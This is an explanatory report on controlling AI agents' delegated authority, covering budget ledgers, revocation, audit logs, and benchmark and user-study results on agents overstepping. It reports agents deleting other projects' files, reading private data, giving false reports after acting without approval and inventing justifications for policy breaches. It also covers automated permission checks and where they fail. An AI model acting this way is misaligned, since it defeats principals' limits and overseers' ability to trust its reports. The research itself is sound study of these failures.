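Conditions on a link allow different types of delegation. A temporal delegation expires at a set time, and a conditional one might work only inside the company's network. A depth-bounded delegation can pass through at most *K* further delegates. The manager in the example would set *K* = 1 to allow the helpers but nobody below them. A group delegation takes effect only if enough people approve it, such as two out of three directors.

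Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system approves an agent's request, the chain of delegation begins with a person who has the required permission. If the firm removes the manager's permission, the agent and both helpers lose theirs at the next request, and nobody has to track down their grants. Adding agents to the system does not change the permissions of human staff.

The graph can show whether a helper may place orders, but it does not keep a running total of what the helpers have spent, so the monthly limit needs a different mechanism. Ibrahim and Li note that the underlying language has no general way to count even the approvals for a group delegation.

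### Two helpers and one balance

Late in the month, the agent has spent £37,000 and has £3,000 left. The two helpers each try to place a £2,500 order at the same moment.

| Step | Separate checks | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| First helper asks for £2,500 | Balance is £3,000, so the order passes | System sets aside £2,500, leaving £500 |
| Second helper asks for £2,500 | Balance still reads £3,000, so the order passes | Only £500 is available, so the system refuses |
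| Total for the month | £42,000 | £39,500 |

Each check is correct on its own, since £2,500 is below both the limit per order and the balance the helper can see. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves in general that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. More checks of the same kind do not help, because none of them covers the total.

Reservation works because the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Wei and Xiong prove that shared limits then hold no matter how many agents act at once. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, an agent has $5,000 left for the month when two requests for $4,000 each arrive, and only one succeeds.

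Another solution is to divide the money in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, an agent that delegates work also transfers part of its budget and can no longer spend that part itself. In an early version, an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to a helper, but the next version fixed this.

If the money is divided so that each helper has £1,500, neither can place a £2,500 order, although the firm could afford one. But the helpers can keep working when they lose contact with the central ledger. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that some such division is unavoidable, because two helpers that cannot communicate risk spending the same money twice if both are free to spend it.

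A shared ledger also has to cover the right set of grants. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents can extract from a database, charges everything done under a grant and its descendants to one ledger, but a second grant from the same person has its own ledger. If a firm copied this design, the manager could give more agents another £40,000 a month each. Every agent would stay within its limit, so the firm would need a monthly limit on the manager to control the total.

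### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Reservation can still fail if the system releases the money too early. Suppose the first helper sends its payment of £2,500 but gets no reply. After a minute the system treats the payment as failed and returns the money to the balance. The second helper spends it, and then the first payment goes through.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping the money set aside until there is proof of what happened. At any time, the following sum must hold:

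available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is on its way from one delegate to another, and quarantined money belongs to a payment whose outcome is unknown. In the example, £37,000 is committed, £2,500 is quarantined and £500 is available, which adds up to the £40,000 the manager granted. The system moves the £2,500 to "committed" if the payment is confirmed, and makes it available again if there is proof that the payment can no longer happen. If nobody can ever find out what happened to the payment, the system writes off the £2,500 as forfeited. The firm may therefore lose the use of money it never spent, but it cannot exceed the limit.

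The helper must not simply try again either. Payment services often recognise a repeated request by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, for example by altering or splitting the order or using a different tool. The new attempt may then lack the old identifier, and the service will treat it as a separate purchase.

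### One purchase in three orders

At the start of the next month, the Leeds office needs £12,000 of laptops. This is above the agent's limit of £5,000 per order, so the order should go to the manager. Instead, the agent places three orders of £4,000 each. Each order is within the limit, the reservations succeed, and £28,000 remains for the month. The log contains three complete entries under a valid grant.

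The monthly limit caps how much the agent can spend by splitting orders, but the manager never gets to decide on the laptops. The agent may have split the order because a supplier's website kept failing, rather than to avoid the manager.

A firm could count all orders from one supplier within thirty days as a single order. That would stop the second laptop order, because the total would reach £8,000. But it would also stop the second of two unrelated £3,000 orders for paper. The agent could also get around the rule by buying the laptops from three suppliers. A better rule would tie every order to a numbered purchase request and apply the £5,000 limit to the request. The agent must not be able to create requests, or it could split those too.

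None of the mechanisms described so far applies such a rule by default. Muruaga's prohibited combinations are defined by type of action, so they don't distinguish three orders from one. The split purchase shows the lack of limits on combined effects that Surapani and colleagues noted in their review of 89 sources.

### When the manager leaves

The manager then resigns, and the firm withdraws the manager's authority. The agent and the helper that buys office supplies have no other source of authority, so they should lose theirs too. But the IT director has separately authorised the other helper to buy equipment. A simple cascade would revoke everything below the manager and stop that helper in the middle of the IT director's work.

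Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, revoke only the delegates that have no other valid source. Let *G* be the graph of delegations and *e* the link that somebody withdraws. Let reach(*G*) be the set of delegates that can trace an unbroken path back to a valid source. The delegates that lose their authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

where the backslash means "without". These are the delegates that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. In the example, they include the agent and the supplies helper but not the equipment helper.

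The formula assumes that one valid source is enough. If the firm's rules required both the manager and the IT director to authorise the equipment helper, the helper should stop too, and Liu and colleagues say that such policies need a different formula. In their work on revocation, Zhu and Wang require a helper that continues to switch formally from the old grant to the remaining source, while the system accounts for anything the helper has already started under the old grant. The equipment helper would then be subject to the IT director's limits.

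If the manager and the IT director leave on the same day, the system must process both departures together. If it processes them separately against the same graph, the equipment helper still appears to have another source of authority each time, so it keeps its authority. Liu and colleagues tested separate processing on nearly 40,000 sets of simultaneous withdrawals in random graphs. It revoked too little authority in about 21% of them.

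The firm also has to decide what happens to the grants the manager made. *ResidualAuth* (2026) contrasts deleting them with keeping them inactive and restoring them if the manager regains authority. Keeping them makes sense when someone is suspended for a week. Deletion seems safer when someone leaves, because if the firm rehired the manager two years later, an agent that everyone had forgotten could start buying again.

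Shutting down the agent can also leave nobody to order the office's paper, and because the agent no longer places orders, no refused order will alert anyone. The revocation conditions should therefore name someone to take over the decisions, or at least someone for the system to alert when a grant ends without a replacement.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Months later, an auditor may need to check whether the equipment helper had authority for an order in May. A register that keeps only the current limits can't show this. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, each amendment, suspension or revocation of a grant is a new entry linked to the earlier one, not an edit, so the auditor can establish what authority an agent had on any past date.

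An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete them. The version that Liu and colleagues built regularly issues a signed checkpoint containing the number of entries and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the log's history). An auditor who has kept an old checkpoint can tell if a later log is shorter or has a different history.

The log must also link each action to its grant, since Mishra and Sharad proved that nobody can reliably work out the link afterwards. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) does this with signed receipts. Each receipt identifies the delegation and the exact versions of the rules that applied, so an outsider can rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same.

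The system also checks whether the owner would currently want an action that the agent is allowed to take. For example, an agent may be allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount, but the owner may want a manager to review some of them or may have banned refunds at certain times of year. The system combines the grant of authority, the owner's rules and the website's description of what the action does, and applies the strictest result. A manager's approval can satisfy the owner's rules but cannot extend the grant.

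An order that bypasses the system, for example on a supplier's own website, still leaves no receipt.

### One register for staff and agents

Most of these designs were made for agents. The ChainIT Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues describe, puts staff and agents in the same versioned register. The register records who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. It covers individuals, groups that must approve jointly, organisations acting through representatives, and software agents. An agent has no authority of its own and can receive it only from someone in the register who may delegate.

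In the paper's example, a finance director called Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. The same register lets Jane give a procurement agent authority to pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent may not redelegate. Payments by Jane and by the agent go through the same steps:

1. The system writes out the payment in a standard form and computes a digest, a fingerprint of details such as the payee, the bank account and the amount.
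2. It checks the payment against the current version of the register and against evidence such as sanctions screening.
3. It reserves the money.
4. If the payment needs approval, the approvers approve that exact digest, and the system repeats its checks.
5. It issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. The program that connects to the bank computes the digest again and compares the two before sending the payment.

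If a fraudster changes the supplier's bank account after Jane has approved a payment, the digests no longer match and the payment stops. This check protects Jane's payments as much as the agent's. When the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, Jane and a second person can approve it, but the agent's own limit stays at $5,000.

In the purchasing example, a shared register would let an auditor look up the manager and find both the manager's own orders and everything the agent and helpers did under the manager's authority. The firm would also have only one record to change when the manager left.

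ChainIT sells the technology, and all five of the paper's authors are its executives. The paper reports no tests and gives no figures for delay, errors or attacks stopped. It lists remaining risks, including deceived approvers, colluding staff, and a hijacked agent that can still use its key. According to the paper, existing payment networks do not generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so a bank or payment processor would need a special connection.

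### What the prototypes measured

Researchers have tested several of the other mechanisms, mostly in simulations.

| Design | Test | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga: narrower scopes and prohibited combinations | 3,154 cases, including three published sets of attacks on agents | At most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of checks, on an idle machine | Data theft in one set fell from 75–100% to 0% |
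| Ibrahim and Li: relationship graph | 13 simulated file-sharing and chat systems | Median below 7 milliseconds per check | Checks stayed fast with over 780,000 relationships |
| Liu and colleagues: selective revocation | 500 runs of agent workflows | About 2 milliseconds to find who loses authority among 2,000 agents, and about half a second to verify the proof | Kept the shared agent working in all 320 cases where it had another source |

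Muruaga's test is demanding in that it inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results do not depend on whether the model would have fallen for the attack. Checking actions against a declared task also reduced successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The remaining attacks show that a harmful action can still fit the declared task.

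This protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The guarantee about prohibited combinations holds only if somebody has listed every combination that matters.

Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle. In Ibrahim and Li's largest simulations, the average check took about twice as long with agents as without them, because a few checks were slow. But a delay of a few milliseconds matters little when an agent may take seconds to choose its next action.

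Liu and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones. A full cascade stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases. A cascade limited to one organisation's records missed someone in all 880 cases where authority had passed to another organisation. The researchers set up these workflows themselves, so the figures do not show how often such cases arise in practice. The researchers also extracted 47 workflows from 28 existing applications and found that 31 of the workflows had components with more than one caller, which suggests that shared agents are not rare.

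Zhu and Wang tested their budget system by crashing its processes and by repeating, delaying and losing messages. The budget limit held in every sequence they tried, and their tests caught a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout. They did not test the system with a commercial language model or in a working business.

Wei and Xiong think access control for agents must govern five things: grants, plans, delegation, the flow of data, and changes over time. None of the 55 recent systems they examined handled all five. They propose a model that would, but they have not yet measured how it works in use.

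### Turning a loose mandate into limits

All of these tests started with rules that were already written down precisely. A real manager is more likely to say, "Keep the Leeds office supplied, and check with me about anything big." Someone then has to turn "anything big" into a limit such as £5,000 an order, and the three laptop orders show how such a limit can fail to capture what the manager meant.

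The designs mostly rely on people to define the limits of delegated authority. Muruaga requires whoever starts a session to list the permitted resources and actions. Kaul and colleagues have the owner write the rules, and ChainIT makes each organisation responsible for its own rules. Ibrahim and Li let the policy's designer define when one scope is narrower than another.

South and colleagues propose translating permissions from ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. A manager would not have to write code, and could read the rules and correct obvious mistakes. But an auditor can tell from the rules only what the system enforced, which may differ from what the manager meant.

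Zhou and Zhang separate the problem into two parts. The first is to write a policy *P* that expresses what the principal wants. The second is to make sure that the system preserves it. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The credential is valid, and the agent can use it to write to Bob. To rule this out, the system must satisfy

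α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Here *M*(*P*) stands for the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and ℰ for all the effects they allow. The function α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The formula therefore requires that the system allow only what the policy permits. A program can verify this if the policy and tool descriptions are in a suitably restricted formal language and agents cannot bypass the controls.

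No such formula exists for the first part, because the manager's wishes are not written down in a form that a program could compare with *P*. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing people the exact limits before they approve a policy and keeping the approved version. That would catch a limit of £50,000 that should have been £5,000. But a manager who saw "£5,000 an order" would probably approve it and realise only after the laptops arrived that the limit should have applied to the whole purchase.

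## Experiments on agents: how often they exceed what they were authorised to do

A manager who tells an agent to "check with me about anything big" relies on the agent to recognise what is big. Several research groups have measured how often agents stay within such limits when no system enforces them.

### A test that leaves the forbidden path open

AuthorizationBench, the test in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, starts from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Its designers found the cases in online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They wrote up each one as an "authorization contract" with three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that went beyond the instruction. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion and oversteps if it includes at least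 one of the listed actions, so it can do both or neither.

The designers then created 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, with a language model doing most of the rewriting. This brought the total to 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare.

The test environment does not block the forbidden action, so a tool that can delete files will delete one whether or not the principal asked for that. Every task can be completed without exceeding the agent's authority. The run continues after the agent finishes the task, because some agents exceed their authority afterwards. A second language model plays the principal and replies only when the agent contacts it. It approves proposals that fit the instruction and refuses the forbidden action, but it does not volunteer the limits of the agent's authority.

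Four models attempted every task at both low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools). These 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs.

Agents overstepped in 1,315 of these runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. A language model judged the runs. A person independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model about overstepping in 97. In one of the disagreements, the principal had asked the agent to send someone the dates of some shows, and the agent added the venue, city and ticket tier. The person, but not the model, counted this as overstepping.

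About 92% of the overstepping in AuthorizationBench happened in runs that completed the task, so a principal who checked only the result would have had little reason to look further. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports the same problem in programming, where agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs while appearing to finish the job. In AuthorizationBench, another 106 runs overstepped without completing the task. In one, an agent looking for a quarterly target figure searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and carried on until it ran out of steps.

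The designers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations, giving 720 sets of three runs. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets. If every run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, nearly half of the sets would include at least one case. Agents therefore seem to overstep repeatedly on particular tasks, and a test that leaves those tasks out could make an agent look much safer than it is.

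### What made overstepping more or less likely

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.3% of runs with low reasoning effort and 19.1% with high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents did not clearly overstep less often when the forbidden action would cause harm. Most safety tests check for damage, so they do not detect an agent that exceeds its instructions harmlessly, for example by adding a reaction to its principal's code submission. AuthorizationBench has 91 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Across the whole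 test, 36.6% of the overstepping came from tasks without direct harm. Overstepping of this kind is especially likely to go unnoticed in an organisation, because no damage prompts anyone to investigate.

In 87 pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under attack (17.6%; *p* = 0.002). The ordinary pressures included vague instructions, urgent-looking items next to the task, and permitted methods that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The attacks used planted commands or forged approvals.

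*Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle an airline's customer requests, found a starker contrast. No agent paid in 144 attempts when a customer's message contained a fake system command to issue a $500 travel credit, but agents paid in 27 of 36 when a customer politely asked for compensation that the airline's rules did not allow. The attacks in both tests were fairly easy to recognise, so a more skilful attacker might do better.

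### Asking the principal

Agents in AuthorizationBench consulted the principal before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent had consulted the principal.

This association doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping. The agents decided when to ask, and whatever made an agent cautious enough to ask in a particular run may also have kept it within its authority. Agents asked the principal something in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these every question came after the first unauthorised action and so couldn't have prevented it. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would have to require it in some randomly chosen runs and not in others. They would also need real principals,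 since the simulated one was always available and never approved a forbidden action, whereas a busy person might approve one.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to an experiment, comparing the same models in four products on harmless requests such as tidying a folder. Agents overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 5.4–27.7% in the three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. But the products also differ in other ways, and OpenHands had almost no advantage in AuthorizationBench, where its rate was 18.1%, against 19.6% and 19.7% for the other two harnesses.

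Agents may also consult users less often than their answers in a test suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) first showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead, seek permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then had to carry out the same 48 tasks with tools. All ten consulted the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. Still, an organisation that vets an agent by asking what it would do will probably overestimate how often it consults the user.

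### A permitted route and a tempting shortcut

The Authorization Drift Benchmark looks at agents that overstep because extra access or an extra action seems useful. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, define an agent's boundary as

*B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*),

where *D* is the data it may access, *T* the tools it may use, *S* the scope of the task and *H* how long its activity may continue. "Drift" means that at least one action falls outside *B* without an attacker having prompted it. Each of the 648 tasks has a permitted route that is meant to be sufficient, along with several tempting shortcuts.

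In one task, a user called Priya asks an agent to create a poll for a planning meeting, close it after four people have voted and report the winning time. This needs only three tool calls, but the tools' replies also contain details such as a field recommending calendar invitations. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the invitations, saved a summary and then openly listed both as completed work. It apparently treated the field as part of the job.

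Thirteen models produced 25,207 runs, including some in more elaborate harnesses. The table gives the results with a minimal harness.

| Models | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen (five models) | 90.3–92.5% | 43.4–60.5% | 37.0–52.7% |
| Mistral (three models) | 81.3–82.9% | 23.6–32.3% | 54.9–62.7% |
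| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama (three models) | 26.9–62.7% | 2.9–16.8% | 25.1–53.3% |

More capable models tended to drift more. Across the 13 models, the correlation between task completion and drift was 0.86. This is probably partly because an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest drift rate, at 2.9%, but completed only 26.9% of tasks. AuthorizationBench found no such correlation, but all four models it tested completed at least 83% of their tasks.

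A more elaborate harness that separates planning from execution had a similar effect. It cut drift in Qwen3.6-35B from 61% to 8% of runs, but the share of drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from agents failing to do the work.

The most common kind of drift was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. Agents tended to widen the task or prolong their activity later in the run. A limit on early searches would therefore do little to stop an agent from continuing after the job is done.

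Most tasks could be completed without overstepping. Cao and colleagues gave eight models four attempts each at every task, and on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without drift. On another 8% no run succeeded, and on the remaining 5% every successful run drifted. But the 86% includes tasks where only one of up to 32 attempts succeeded without drift. On the average task, only about a third of attempts did.

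A human audit found further problems with the tasks. One person examined 20 of them and found a feasible permitted route in only 14 (70%). The audit's standard was stricter than whether some agent had once succeeded, because every step had to be necessary and every input had to come from the instruction or an earlier tool reply. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. Where no permitted route exists, an agent can stay within its authority only by stopping or asking, so a high drift rate partly reflects the design of the task.

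### Why the rates differ

Neither benchmark measures how often agents overstep in ordinary work. AuthorizationBench built every task around an action that some agent had already taken without authority. Cao and colleagues went further by testing whether each task induced violations. To pass automatically, a task had to produce a planned violation in at least two of eight trial runs by two models. A language model revised tasks that failed, and those that still failed went to a person. Cao and colleagues describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how common drift is. One of the two trial models, Qwen3.6-35B, later had the highest drift rate, perhaps partly because the revisions had tuned the tasks to elicit violations from it.

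The definitions differ as well:

| Test | What counts as overstepping | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | An action listed in the contract, based on a real case | 10.5–26.6% of runs |
| Authorization Drift Benchmark | Any listed tool call outside the boundary, including breaches of unwritten norms | 2.9–60.5% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | An unrequested change, or an unrequested look at sensitive data, during a harmless coding task | 0.2–27.7% of runs |

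The more opportunities a task gives an agent to overstep, the more runs will include a violation. Most tasks in the Authorization Drift Benchmark contain six planned violations. An agent with an independent 5% chance of committing each one would overstep in about 26% of runs. Both benchmarks also miss any unauthorised action that their designers did not list, so the rates may be too low even for the tasks they cover.

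*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents deliberately incomplete instructions for managing software systems and reports violations in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted. It leaves out the runs in which the agent held back, so the rate across all runs would be lower.

The wording of the instruction also affects how often agents overstep. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, differing only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. With one model in Claude Code, removing that statement raised overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1%. When they varied other features of the tasks at the same time, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so the larger figure applies to tasks that are especially sensitive to wording.

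Part of the boundary in the Authorization Drift Benchmark is unwritten. Cao and colleagues derive it from the environment's policy and "implicit professional norms", and one type of violation is acting without the confirmation that a reasonable professional would seek first. Priya also asks for the follow-up to suit how well the team members know one another. An agent could take this as a reason to look up the voters' profiles, which is a violation under the benchmark. The vagueness is deliberate, because the model that revised the tasks had instructions to add such requests wherever an agent had no reason to seek more information.

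People do not agree on these boundaries either. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios and agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). In eight of the 12 scenarios where the user had not asked for the proposed action, most of the students would still have let the agent take it. Some of the drift that Cao and colleagues measured may therefore be conduct that many principals would accept, or a sign that the grant was too vague to establish whether the agent was authorised to act.

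### Breaking a rule without checking it

An agent may overstep because it never checked the rule, or because it learned that the rule forbids the action and went ahead anyway. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, examined this with an existing test in which agents handle airline bookings under a written policy. They ran three openly available models on 20 tasks. Qwen3.8 never broke the policy, Gemma-4 broke it in at most 10% of runs, and gpt-oss broke it in 20–35%, depending on the set-up.

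In some runs, as soon as an agent opened a customer's reservation, the system showed it whether the policy allowed an action. Agents went against that ruling once in 95 cases. The agents broke the rules because they had not checked whether the action was allowed. Two thirds of gpt-oss's forbidden cancellations involved reservations it had never opened.

A second experiment supports this. Fayyazi and colleagues took 99 points at which other agents had broken the airline's policy and had the three models continue. At these points, gpt-oss broke the policy 40% of the time, Gemma-4 15% and Qwen3.8 6%. When the researchers added to each history a question about whether that exact action was allowed, along with the correct answer that it was not, gpt-oss and Gemma-4 never broke the policy and Qwen3.8 did so once.

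Giving agents the relevant facts was less effective at preventing forbidden actions than giving them a ruling. In Fayyazi and colleagues' own tasks, one fact, such as a line in a policy or a message from the owner, decides whether an action is allowed. Four models still took the forbidden action in 2–13% of runs after reading that fact. A likely reason for the difference is that these agents had to work out what the fact implied, while the airline agents received an answer about the specific action. In *Context2Agent Bench*, agents paid the ineligible compensation in 23 of the 31 attempts in which their set-up already contained the rule.

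Some agents on Fayyazi and colleagues' tasks also asked for permission after they had acted, usually as if they had not yet done so. When the approver refused, the agent might report that it had been unable to proceed, although the action had already succeeded. Final reports were false in 70% of the violations followed by such a request and in 8% of other violations. An auditor who read only the approval records would see a request and a refusal and conclude that the control had worked. The auditor would need a timestamped log of the actions to find the gap.

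Older commercial models sometimes invented a justification before exceeding their authority. In published runs of the airline test by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, 227 changes to bookings broke the policy. Before 26% of these, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that the booking was less than 24 hours old. The agents made no such false statements before any of the 667 permitted changes. Exceeding authority remains a problem in newer models. Fayyazi and colleagues cite OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release, partly because the model did not stay within its authority reliably enough.

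The airline's policy is unclear in places. It forbids changes to basic economy bookings, but *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that the policy does not mention cancelling a booking and making a new one to the same effect. An agent that does this may count as breaking the policy even though the airline never decided whether to allow it.

Clear rules help: three of the models Pochampally tested made the right choice between acting and asking at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled the matter. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of identical requests, where one detail of the context determined whether the request was authorised. Without information about who had authorised what, models handled both requests correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. When the system labelled the source of each tool's output and listed what the user was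 allowed to do, the figure rose to 49%, but the models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests on average. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check authorisation.

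## Experiments on people: whether approvals and permission rules catch overstepping

The most common check outside the model is to have a person approve each action. Before an agent runs a command or sends a file, its software shows a permission prompt and waits for a yes or no. This check works only if the person notices when an action exceeds the authority the agent was given.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

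The largest test of whether people notice overstepping comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report on the company's programming agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

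Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who have seen dozens of harmless prompts stop reading them. But fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure, because testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even near the start.

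The participants may have been less careful than usual, since the code was not their own and they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the agent that contains the automated check. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points to the 11% of commands that the automated check missed and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

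The catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a check that refused everything would also have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic did not report one for this experiment. Its earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

### Dangerous or unauthorised

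The testers and the automated check both had to recognise danger, which is easier than recognising that an ordinary action goes beyond what was authorised. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) collected 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. They counted 291 of the 1,435 tool calls as going beyond what the user had authorised. An earlier version of Anthropic's automated check stopped six of them, or 2.1%. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. The check allowed this because it treated operations on local files as safe.

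The automated check did much better on 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic's agents had attempted without authority in real sessions, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A model can learn from general experience which commands are destructive, but it can tell what a particular user has agreed to only from that user's words and circumstances.

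### How a click becomes a standing grant

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. The rules that users save to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users who allow almost anything is somewhere between a quarter and a half. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off.

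Some users create such rules with a single click. When the agent asks to run a project's tests, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule that also applies to future sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. A rule for the test command alone is fairly narrow, but one that covers Python lets the agent run any program it writes, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

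The same thing happens at OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of the company's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself with the safeguards turned off.

People often approve a permission prompt just to make it go away. In a user study by Li and colleagues, 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. But the software records a lasting permission, usually with no purpose, limit or end date.

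In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry and gives it standing permission to search files so that it can find the prices. The permission isn't limited to a folder, so the agent can later search all the user's files, and a similar rule for email lets it send out what it finds. No prompt appears because every call matches a saved rule. In the 50 real sessions, rules of this kind would have stopped none of the 291 unauthorised calls.

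In an organisation, the employee who clicks to grant such a permission may not have the authority to do so. A clerk who is allowed to read customer records for one complaint may have no right to give a program permanent access to them. The new permission is also stored in the clerk's settings file, so people who consult the authority register won't see it.

One remedy is to make a narrow permission as easy to choose as a broad one. Li and colleagues built a system that offers to allow an action for one file or folder and asks again if the agent goes further. It caught 278 of the 291 unauthorised calls, although the researchers had labelled those calls by the system's own definition of a boundary. Participants chose a lasting rule in 46.3% of decisions with this system, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, so people seem willing to decide in advance if the rule is narrow enough.

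### Rules written before the agent starts

A user could also set rules before the agent starts a task instead of during it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions, and the other seven overstepped, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

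The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

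| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant relative to the group that approved every action, but not relative to the automated-review group.

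The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overstepping actions therefore came back to participants as prompts, and they approved 133 of these 199 actions. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so users had explicitly approved about 90% of the overstepping actions that went through.

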